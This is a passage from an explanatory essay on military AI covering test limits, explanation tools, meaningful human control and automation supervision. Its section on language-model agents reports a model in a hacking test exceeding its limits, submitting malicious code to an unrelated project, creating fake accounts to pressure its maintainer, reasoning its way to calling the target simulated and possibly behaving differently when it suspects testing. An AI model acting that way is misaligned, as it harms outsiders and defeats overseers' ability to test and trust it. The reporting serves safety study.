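The trials must also be independent. A thousand frames from one video of one tank are closer to a single trial than to a thousand, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause one in the rest.

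Most importantly, the result holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose that 1 per cent of real missions take place in heavy smoke, and the testers match that proportion. Their 30,000 failure-free trials then include 300 in smoke, which show only that the system fails less than once in 100 uses there. A commander on a smoky day should therefore rely on the figure of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times worse than the advertised one. If the testers ran no trials in smoke, they have no figure for those conditions.

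Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Thirty conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, snow or a scratched lens, produce more than a billion combinations. Scharre concludes that better testing can reduce the risk of failure but never eliminate it.

American weapon reviewers had an established approach to safety before the current wave of AI. NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, described it as building trust through operational necessity, risk avoidance and reliable engineering design. Kuntz (2025) found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools to assess systematically, let alone predict, how accurate its AI would be in war. In *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan (2023) recommend that militaries test such weapons throughout their lives and introduce them gradually, within clearly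 defined operating conditions. This suits the limits of testing, since testers can thoroughly sample only a narrow set of conditions.

### What explanation tools reveal

Some researchers hope to reduce opacity with "explainable AI", tools that try to explain why a system produced an output. One common type draws a heat map over the photograph to mark the pixels that most affected the label. If the map highlights the mud instead of the tank, the developer learns that the network relied on the background. But a map that highlights the turret doesn't show how the network used those pixels, and the map for a wrong label can look just as sensible.

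A second type fits a simple, readable rule to the network's answers for images similar to the one in question. The rule may describe those answers well but fail on a slightly different image, because the network does not use it.

More fundamentally, a heat map may not reflect what the network learned. A developer can test this by scrambling the network's weights and drawing the map again. Some popular methods have failed this test because the map barely changed.

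Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a philosophical essay about military and medical AI, cites several studies for the claim that models with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as those without. Wood adds that an explanation helps only people who already have grounds to trust it, and that a wrong explanation may do more harm than none. Wood warns against relying on explanation tools alone but expects them to have some value. Even an imperfect heat map may help a developer find errors before a weapon enters service, but a soldier with ten seconds to decide has no way to check it.

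Many large language models, which generate text, write out a "chain of thought" as they work through a task before acting. Recent tests in Britain suggest that this text can be a poor guide to whether an action is justified, even though anyone who understands the language can read it and it looks like a much better explanation than other AI software offers.

### Language-model agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, which run programs, examine the results and choose what to do next. This means they can choose the wrong course of action, as well as make the labelling errors that a classifier can make.

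In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

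In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described a replay of the episode in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

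With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when questioned, that attacking would harm real people.

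The chains of thought were not a reliable warning of this. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit mention of harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad reasons for saying no. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, a kind of file that many human programmers also keep. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the claim that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

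Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a kind of motivated reasoning. They suggest that training the model to complete tasks may have produced it, though they had little information about that training. Someone who had tested Mythos 5 by asking it about right and wrong would have badly misjudged how it would act.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results show that testing one version may reveal little about the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5, then fell to 1 per cent or less in three more recent models. UK AISI separately analysed attempts to cheat in its hacking tests. It found no clear trend with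 a model's capability and suggested that the details of training mattered more.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the fall in Anthropic's newer models reflected better behaviour or a better ability to recognise the test. The newer models far more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in just 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's results are uncertain for a related reason, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results.

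These were general-purpose models doing hacking exercises, so the percentages do not predict how a military system would behave. But they reveal a problem with the 3/*n* calculation, which assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials as in use. A vehicle classifier has no way to adjust its behaviour to being tested, but an agent might. If it does, 30,000 clean trials may show only that it behaves well when it appears to be in a trial, and running more trials would not solve the problem.

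### Can measured reliability replace understanding?

Soldiers have long relied on devices they don't understand. Few could explain how a missile's seeker works, and they judge it by whether the missile hits its target. Wood similarly argues that if an opaque system has worked as intended across many test conditions, people have good reason to consider it capable and reliable. People trust one another in the same way, without seeing into each other's minds.

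Wood prefers to compare AI software to military dogs. A handler can't explain a dog's decisions, but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Similarly, an experienced tank commander may feel that something is wrong with a vehicle before any instrument shows it. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, takes the opposing view that users who don't understand a system well enough will lose the ability to predict it.

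Wood is right that people don't need to understand every step inside a machine. For a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open water, a long record of trials in similar conditions is probably better evidence than any explanation of the software. But the argument from older devices leaves out the engineers. Even if a soldier doesn't know how a fuse works, its designers do, and their knowledge of physics lets them predict from test results how it will behave in untested conditions. If the fuse works at −20°C and at 40°C, they have good reason to expect it to work at 10°C. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do between the cases it was tested on.

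Unrepresentative trials are therefore a more serious problem for learned software than for a fuse, and familiarity doesn't solve it. An operator who has watched a classifier for a year in the desert has a feel for how it behaves there. The first week in a northern city may resemble nothing in that experience, but the classifier will still display high confidence scores.

Identical copies of a program can also all make the same mistake at the same time. Scharre points out that people's mistakes are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do this. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each of which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given mission. If their failures are independent, the army should expect about one wrong attack per mission, and the chance of more than ten is about one in 100 million. If instead all the drones fail whenever a certain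 kind of haze appears, and it appears on one mission in 1,000, the average is still one wrong attack per mission, but all 1,000 drones will attack the wrong target on that one mission and none will on the other 999.

A test that reports only the average failure rate can't distinguish between these two armies. Mechanical weapons may share a manufacturing defect too, but a defective shell doesn't search for new targets. Handlers with 1,000 dogs would also be better off, since the dogs differ and are unlikely to all misjudge the same smell.

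Wood also assumes that the weapon is reliable and predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects, and accepts that using a fundamentally unpredictable one would be impermissible. Testers can establish that the gun at sea meets this standard before anyone relies on it. Trials have trouble showing the same for a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town, where civilians drive similar trucks and the enemy is trying to deceive the software.

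## What counts as meaningful human control?

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to decide on it and answer for it. Few people in the debate about autonomous weapons argue for giving up human control, but they disagree about what a person must know and do, and when, for that control to be meaningful. Several organisations and scholars have tried to define exact conditions for this, and the same weapon can meet some of their definitions but not others.

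### Origin of the phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 thought this promised very little. The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in its response, *Killer Robots* (2013), which cited a 2011 Ministry of Defence note about a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would take only a small technical step and would be legal if the system properly assessed what the law requires. A person would still have given the drone its mission, so a minister could have called that human control too.

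Article 36 replied that setting the parameters of a mission is not enough, and listed three requirements for "individual attacks". First, operators and planners must have adequate knowledge of the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of an attack in that place. Second, an operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

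Others soon used the phrase without that last part. UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* (2014) warned that the phrase could now mean control over a weapon, over the weapon's critical functions or over each attack. An army that has tested a weapon and decides when to switch it on has thorough control over the weapon in one sense, but it can still have little say over a particular strike.

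### Two test cases

Two invented cases help to separate the definitions.

In the first case, a commander launches a loitering munition into a 4 km by 4 km square of farmland where drone footage showed enemy howitzers an hour ago. The munition searches for up to 30 minutes and dives on the first object that its software classifies as a howitzer. Nobody can recall it. The developers have tested it over similar farmland, the commander has trained with it and knows its measured error rate, and drone footage showed no civilians in the square just before the launch.

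In the second, a decision-support system shows an operator one vehicle after another, each with a photograph, the label "military" and a confidence score. She has ten seconds to approve or reject each one, and another unit attacks those she approves. She has no other information about the vehicles, and nobody has taught her where the software tends to go wrong.

A rule that required only human approval would prohibit the munition, an autonomous weapon system with no human in the loop, but allow the operator's system because she is in the loop. Yet she reviews recommendations on 360 vehicles an hour. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, she sees 18 wrong ones in that time.

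### Informed decisions before an attack

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how people already use weapons. They imagined someone who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. This person fires every shot but has no meaningful control. They compared this with a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to launch a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. They considered the pilot in control, though, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

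They concluded that meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Finally, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

The munition probably meets this standard over farmland. The commander made a conscious decision with good information about the weapon and the area, and Horowitz and Scharre do not require a way to call a weapon back. The operator looks much more like the person with the light bulb. If she had watched the same road for two hours and knew from radio reports that an armoured column was on its way, she would be closer to the pilot, and ten seconds might be enough, because what matters in this account is how much a person already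 knows when the ten seconds begin.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, had proposed a stricter test in 2014. It required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and to be able to react to any change since they planned the attack. They also had to take an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a means of stopping it quickly. Both invented cases fail this test, as do many ordinary weapons. Catapult crews, for example, lacked full awareness of the target area and could not stop a stone after launching it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore rejected the test as an ideal that has rarely existed in war.

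The comparison is a good answer to the demand for full awareness, but it understates what is new about a weapon that searches. A stone lands seconds after its release, whereas the longer a munition searches, the less reliable the commander's knowledge from launch becomes by the time of the strike. During a 30-minute search, a bus driving at 50 km/h can reach the howitzers from 25 km away, far outside the square that the drone checked. During a three-minute search, it could reach them only from within 2.5 km.

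### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, recommends combining three types of control to compensate for the unpredictability of autonomous weapons.

The first type of control limits what the weapon may attack, for which task, for how long, over what area and with what effects. It also includes fail-safe mechanisms and ways to deactivate the weapon. The second type concerns the environment. A military can restrict the weapon's use to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. The third type is human-machine interaction, in which people supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. Boulanin and colleagues argue that users legally need enough control to have "reasonable certainty" about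 the effects of an attack and to limit them as international humanitarian law requires. They add that ethical concerns may call for more control, especially if the weapon targets people.

The munition does well on the first type, since it has a time limit, a boundary and one kind of target. The bus shows a gap in the second, which soldiers could close by blocking the road. The third type is missing. It is unclear how far strict limits on a weapon and its surroundings can make up for that, since the necessary mix depends on context, according to the study. A commander might reasonably claim to be certain enough of the effects over guarded, empty farmland, but the same claim would be absurd in a village.

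This scheme is less useful in the operator's case because it was designed for autonomous weapons, and she knows which vehicle the other unit will attack. She would still fail the test of reasonable certainty, because she cannot tell from a photograph and a score who is in the vehicle or walking past it.

### Understanding at the moment of attack

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) think the interaction between operator and machine matters more than the other two types of control. They studied several accidents involving air defence systems and concluded that operators often had no meaningful control over specific decisions to fire, even though these systems already work within limits on targets and places.

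Bode and Watts set three prerequisites for meaningful human control. Operators need a functional understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need sufficient understanding of the situation and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. In addition, they should be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want states to write these conditions into international law as firm limits.

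The munition fails because nobody sees which object it has chosen or has a chance to question the choice. The operator has that chance in theory, but she does not know the software's weaknesses and has nothing to check its labels against. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, people deliberate about a specific target before they start an attack. At the second, they choose from a program's list of targets. At the third, they approve targets the program has selected, and at the fourth, they have a limited time to veto them. At the bottom level, people have no part in the attack. Bode and Watts warn that at machine speed, approval can turn into a veto with a time limit. This could easily happen to the operator if she gets used to approving every vehicle unless something looks odd, even though officially nothing happens without her consent.

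These conditions would cast doubt on many weapons already in service. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences, which had operated for decades without much dispute about their legality. They argued that a definition that ruled out such weapons would be impractical. Bode and Watts interpret the same history as the gradual acceptance of a smaller and smaller human role, without any public discussion of whether that role was sufficient. Their argument is stronger, because few people outside the armed forces know how crews operate these systems, so a lack of controversy is weak evidence that the crews have enough control. Still, a negotiator who wants governments to sign an agreement will have to take their existing weapons into account.

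### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can have meaningful control without supervising the moment of attack. They build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A process fails to respond to reasons when, for example, a severe fear of open spaces stops someone from running outside to help an injured stranger, even though they see good reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a person's mind to a larger system of people, software and weapons, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

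The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many devices separate a person from the final effect. This applies both to what the system did and to what it would do if the facts were different. For example, one program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and a tank classifier might similarly rely on mud. Such software may classify correctly for a long time without tracking the features that matter.

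Suppose the howitzer's crew are waving a white flag, or a family has taken shelter beside the gun. Either fact is a strong reason not to attack, but a munition that responds only to the shape of a howitzer will dive anyway. Another solution that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow is to arrange the surroundings so that such situations do not arise. For example, a city can give driverless cars their own lanes if the cars cannot cope with cyclists. Soldiers could likewise keep families out of the farmland, but they cannot stop the enemy from surrendering.

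The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and the effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The munition's commander meets both requirements.

The operator's case probably does not. The developers might know that their software mislabels vehicles under trees but consider the strikes the army's responsibility. The operator might know that people will blame her for a wrong strike but wrongly believe that a score of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance that the label is right. Many people would be involved, but none of them would both understand the software's limits and feel responsible for the strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe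 a very similar failure, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate it.

A weapon can satisfy both conditions and still be used to commit a crime. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it in a town for that reason, the weapon is responding to the commander's reasons, and the commander is clearly responsible. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons the weapon should track, which could be the commander's, the designer's or the legislator's. People who disagree about the morality of an attack will also disagree about whether the weapon tracked the right reasons. Tracking is therefore useful for diagnosing a failure but hard for an inspector to certify.

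### The responsibility gap

Tracing is partly an attempt to solve the older problem of responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would create such gaps, because it seems unfair to blame people for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control.

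Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007 by considering who might be responsible for what they do. Programmers seem blameless if they disclosed the weapon's limits and it then did something they could not predict. The commander ordered the launch but did not choose the target. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

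A common reply is that commanders remain answerable for deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version by Roorda, who relies on NATO's procedures for choosing and approving targets. On this view, somebody is responsible whether or not the commander follows the procedures. A commander who follows them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended, and if the commander ignores them, any harm results from a culpable decision.

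Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can be in control from a distance, but doubt that the procedures guarantee it. They borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before each deployment, though an order to consider these things does not make the general able to do so. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff can switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained.

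Roorda's reply also omits the case in which the commander does everything correctly, with excellent test data, and the munition still mistakes a tractor for a howitzer. Nobody misused the weapon, but it did not behave as intended. Some forms of legal liability, such as a duty to pay damages, require little more than having caused the harm, while criminal guilt usually depends on knowledge and intention. A state could therefore compensate the family of a farmer killed in the strike even though no one had committed a crime. An ordinary bomb with a broken fin raises the same difficulty. With opaque software, however, it is harder to find out whether somebody should have foreseen the error, and a commander may find it easier to present a negligent decision as an accident.

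### Control spread across an organisation

All the accounts so far focus on particular people with the right knowledge or powers. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) focuses instead on the military process around them. She argues that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which armed forces have to apply them. Her earlier post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), questions the common assumption that missions with a crew on board meet the standard because the crew directly control the weapon.

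An air strike on a fixed target shows why Ekelhof has doubts about the term "meaningful human control". As Horowitz and Scharre describe such missions, lawyers, staff officers and commanders choose and approve the target in advance. The pilot carries out the mission but does not select the target, and relies on sensors to find it and on computers to guide the weapon. If the person who releases the bomb had to exercise all the control, much conventional bombing would not count as being under meaningful human control. In Ekelhof's view, many people exercise control at different stages of the targeting process, and the term is neither the only nor the best way to describe what they do.

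Other accounts of meaningful human control include the weapon's designers. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Operators guide it, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a co-author of later Article 36 briefing papers has defended a similarly broad reading, saying that even the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control of a weapon.

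This approach helps in the operator's case because it identifies the people who could improve her position. Someone at headquarters chose the ten-second limit, and a developer decided not to show her that the software performs poorly on vehicles under trees. But the approach also makes failures easier to overlook. If the developers rely on the operator to catch mistakes, and she relies on their tests, every stage appears to involve some human judgement even though no one has properly examined the vehicle.

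Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* rejects the idea that input at earlier stages can substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and suggests that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed. Before the air strike, somebody looked at that particular building and decided that it was a lawful target. Nobody at any stage makes such a decision about the particular object that the munition hits, however many careful people are involved.

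### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Munition that searches for 30 minutes | Operator who approves targets in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful, because nobody knows at launch which object it will hit | Fails, because she knows too little about the target and the effects |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably passes over farmland | Fails, unless she already knows the situation well |
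| Boulanin and colleagues | May pass if the area stays free of civilians | Not designed for this case, but she lacks reasonable certainty |
| Bode and Watts | Fails, because nobody can scrutinise or stop the attack | Fails, because she cannot scrutinise the advice properly |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes on tracing, but does not track reasons such as surrender | Probably fails on tracing |
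| Ekelhof | Depends on the planning behind the launch | Depends on who else checks the targets |

The accounts differ less about the operator in the loop than about the munition. Even under the more permissive accounts, her control is meaningful only if she or someone else has examined the targets beforehand.

Horowitz and Scharre disagree with Bode and Watts about the munition because they differ on when a person has to exercise control. For Horowitz and Scharre, a well-informed decision at launch can cover an attack half an hour later. Bode and Watts want someone to understand and question the choice of target itself. The facts of the case matter as much as the definition. If the commander sent the same munition into a busy town, it would also fail Horowitz and Scharre's standard, since nobody could know enough at launch to ensure that the strike would be lawful. Adding a video link and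 an abort button would bring it closer to meeting Bode and Watts's standard, if the person watching had time to use them.

### Judgement, command or mindfulness?

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), the US and British governments both prefer context-dependent wording over a fixed threshold. This has some logic, since a sailor defending against missiles over open water needs less involvement in each shot than a drone operator over a city. The 2012 US policy also backed its wording with practical requirements, such as realistic tests against opponents who adapt, protection against tampering, limits on operating time, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

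"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", though, and Article 36 itself once listed "appropriate" human judgement among the terms for much the same idea. The change from control to judgement matters more, because a standard based on judgement can permit the munition even though its commander has no control after launch. Such a standard also lets the armed forces that want to use a weapon decide how much judgement is appropriate.

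Adam Hepworth and three colleagues propose a more radical change in *Meaningful human command* (2026). They share the term with Devitt's 2023 paper on directives that commanders write in advance, but they base it on mission command, a military tradition in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and lets them work out how. Hepworth and his colleagues argue that control implies micromanagement, which wastes the speed of autonomous machines and fails when the enemy jams the radio link. They also deny that there is an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment.

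They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it is in a radio dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

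Most people would be glad that the vehicle kept going, but it overrode a commander's limit at the one moment when nobody could object. If the munition reached the edge of its square, lost its radio link and decided that the commander's broader purpose justified searching the next village, few people would say the commander was still in command. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which the proposal concedes does not apply to machines in the way it does to people. The proposal's supporters would have to show that a machine can tell which limits it may stretch and which it must never cross.

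By contrast, Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that "meaningful" has come to cover everything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer's decision years before the attack. He also finds the term too passive, since an army can meet the usual requirements with a responsible chain of command and an off switch that nobody touches. He proposes "mindful" control instead, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and judges each use of force deliberately. He says users should also monitor their own thinking and notice when they are tired, biased or short of information.

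Mindfulness could guide both interface design and investigations. An interface could block approval until the operator has checked another source for civilians near the target. After a wrongful strike, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, and whether they trusted or dismissed the AI uncritically. Holland Michel suggests that even if diplomats keep the word "meaningful", they could use mindfulness to judge whether the word applies.

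Mindfulness is the most demanding of these ideas for the operator, and her ten seconds are plainly too short to meet it. It is less useful for the munition, because its commander can be perfectly mindful at launch and still have information that is half an hour out of date at the strike. Attention also can't make up for missing information. An operator who concentrates fully on a misleading photograph may still approve an attack on a bus. Holland Michel calls the standard measurable but does not say how to measure it. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which would seem to exclude a ship's crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile. The standard also depends on people being able to stay alert and critical through hours of mostly correct recommendations.

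## Why do people supervise automated systems poorly?

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people stay alert through long stretches of routine, and most of their results are discouraging. Even an alert supervisor may lack the practice or the information to take over from a machine.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, they were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

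In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and had to report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since 1948, describes a robust drop in detections after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the drop. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a commander can't solve the problem by ordering operators to pay closer attention.

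Three early experiments in different laboratories gave people about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals they detected fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 to just over 50 per cent within two hours. Air-defence crews usually see real threats much less often. Hawley recalls a US general who summed up a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

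Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong during a long watch. Suppose an operator starts by reporting 84 per cent of real threats, and also 16 per cent of harmless blips by mistake. At least three different changes could reduce the detections to 69 per cent:

| What changes | Real threats reported | Harmless blips reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of the watch) | 84% | 16% |
| The operator wants stronger evidence before reporting | 69% | 7% |
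| The operator gets worse at telling threats from harmless blips | 69% | 31% |
| The operator looks away 18 per cent of the time | 69% | 13% |

The calculation uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each blip gives the operator an impression of some strength. These strengths follow one bell curve for harmless blips and another for threats, and the operator reports any blip whose impression is stronger than a threshold. In the first row, the curves are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them. In the second, the threshold is half a standard deviation higher. In the third, the curves are one standard deviation apart and the threshold is again halfway between them.

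In 1963, one team of researchers found that people watching for signals came to need stronger evidence before reporting one, while another found that they became less able to tell signals from noise. *The vigilance decrement* notes that recent work has challenged the second explanation, partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Some of them may have stopped looking, which can resemble a mixture of the other two changes in the data.

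### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much as they could. Operators kept the tasks that designers didn't know how to automate, which often included handling emergencies.

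Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner. An experienced operator can move the plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who is out of practice then struggles to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy corrections. Yet a plant that needs manual control is probably behaving abnormally, so its operator needs more skill than usual.

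Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on being monitored by operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack this experience.

An alarm can monitor the system instead of a person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

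Bainbridge's most serious objection was to having people check computers' decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then asks a person to check it. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong when the person checking knows something the computer doesn't, as Petrov did, but it fits an operator who sees only the computer's data.

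### The slow return to control

Even a skilled operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act before they have time to learn what the process is doing.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley and her colleague Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or suggest decisions. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Their loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

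People may supervise automated systems poorly because their attention lapses or because they lose the feedback they would get from performing the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. For example, a person can watch a program choose a route without understanding the map as they would need to if they worked out the route themselves.

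"Out of the loop" here describes what operators know, so it can apply to people who are formally in or on the loop, with full authority to intervene. If a ship's crew has 17 seconds to identify a missile and fire, a delay of even five seconds would use up almost a third of that time.

### Misuse and disuse

Supervisors also have to judge when to rely on a machine. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Misuse includes automation bias and monitoring failures. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes pilots who kept using automation the whole time it was failing.

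False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate system can produce many of them. Suppose a warning system flags 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, then out of 100,000 aircraft the system flags 99 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones. About nine in ten warnings are false, so a crew could easily start to ignore them.

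The designers could make the system less sensitive, so that it flags 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be genuine, but it would miss ten in every hundred hostile aircraft instead of one. Parasuraman and Riley found that designers often made this trade-off without considering how rare the threat is.

People may have other reasons to reject automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills. It may have been disuse of the automation, but it also gave the operators practice they did not get from monitoring.

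Parasuraman and Riley's third term, "abuse", means that designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for the effect on people. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. The term is a useful corrective to "misuse" and "disuse", which suggest that the operator is at fault.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, combined several of these findings in what she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know critical information and be able to take over. Because failures are rare, people have good reason to trust the machine and direct their attention elsewhere, and they get few chances to practise taking over.

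Endsley illustrated the problem with self-driving cars. Waymo's test cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements (returns to human control) in 2015, and 5,596 miles in 2017. At 30 miles an hour, a driver in 2017 would have waited about 187 hours for each one. But the cars still seemed to need drivers, since Americans drive about 490,000 miles per crash. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many disengagements don't prevent a crash. Waymo now runs cars without a driver to supervise them, which avoids the problem. A military could do the same only with a weapon that is safe enough without supervision.

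More reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 uses and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, so two get through. An improved version makes only one mistake, but the supervisor is now out of practice and catches just 20 per cent. On average, 0.8 mistakes get through, so the upgrade was worthwhile. But planners who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 80 per cent would have expected 0.2, underestimating the risk by a factor of four.

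### Supervising AI agents

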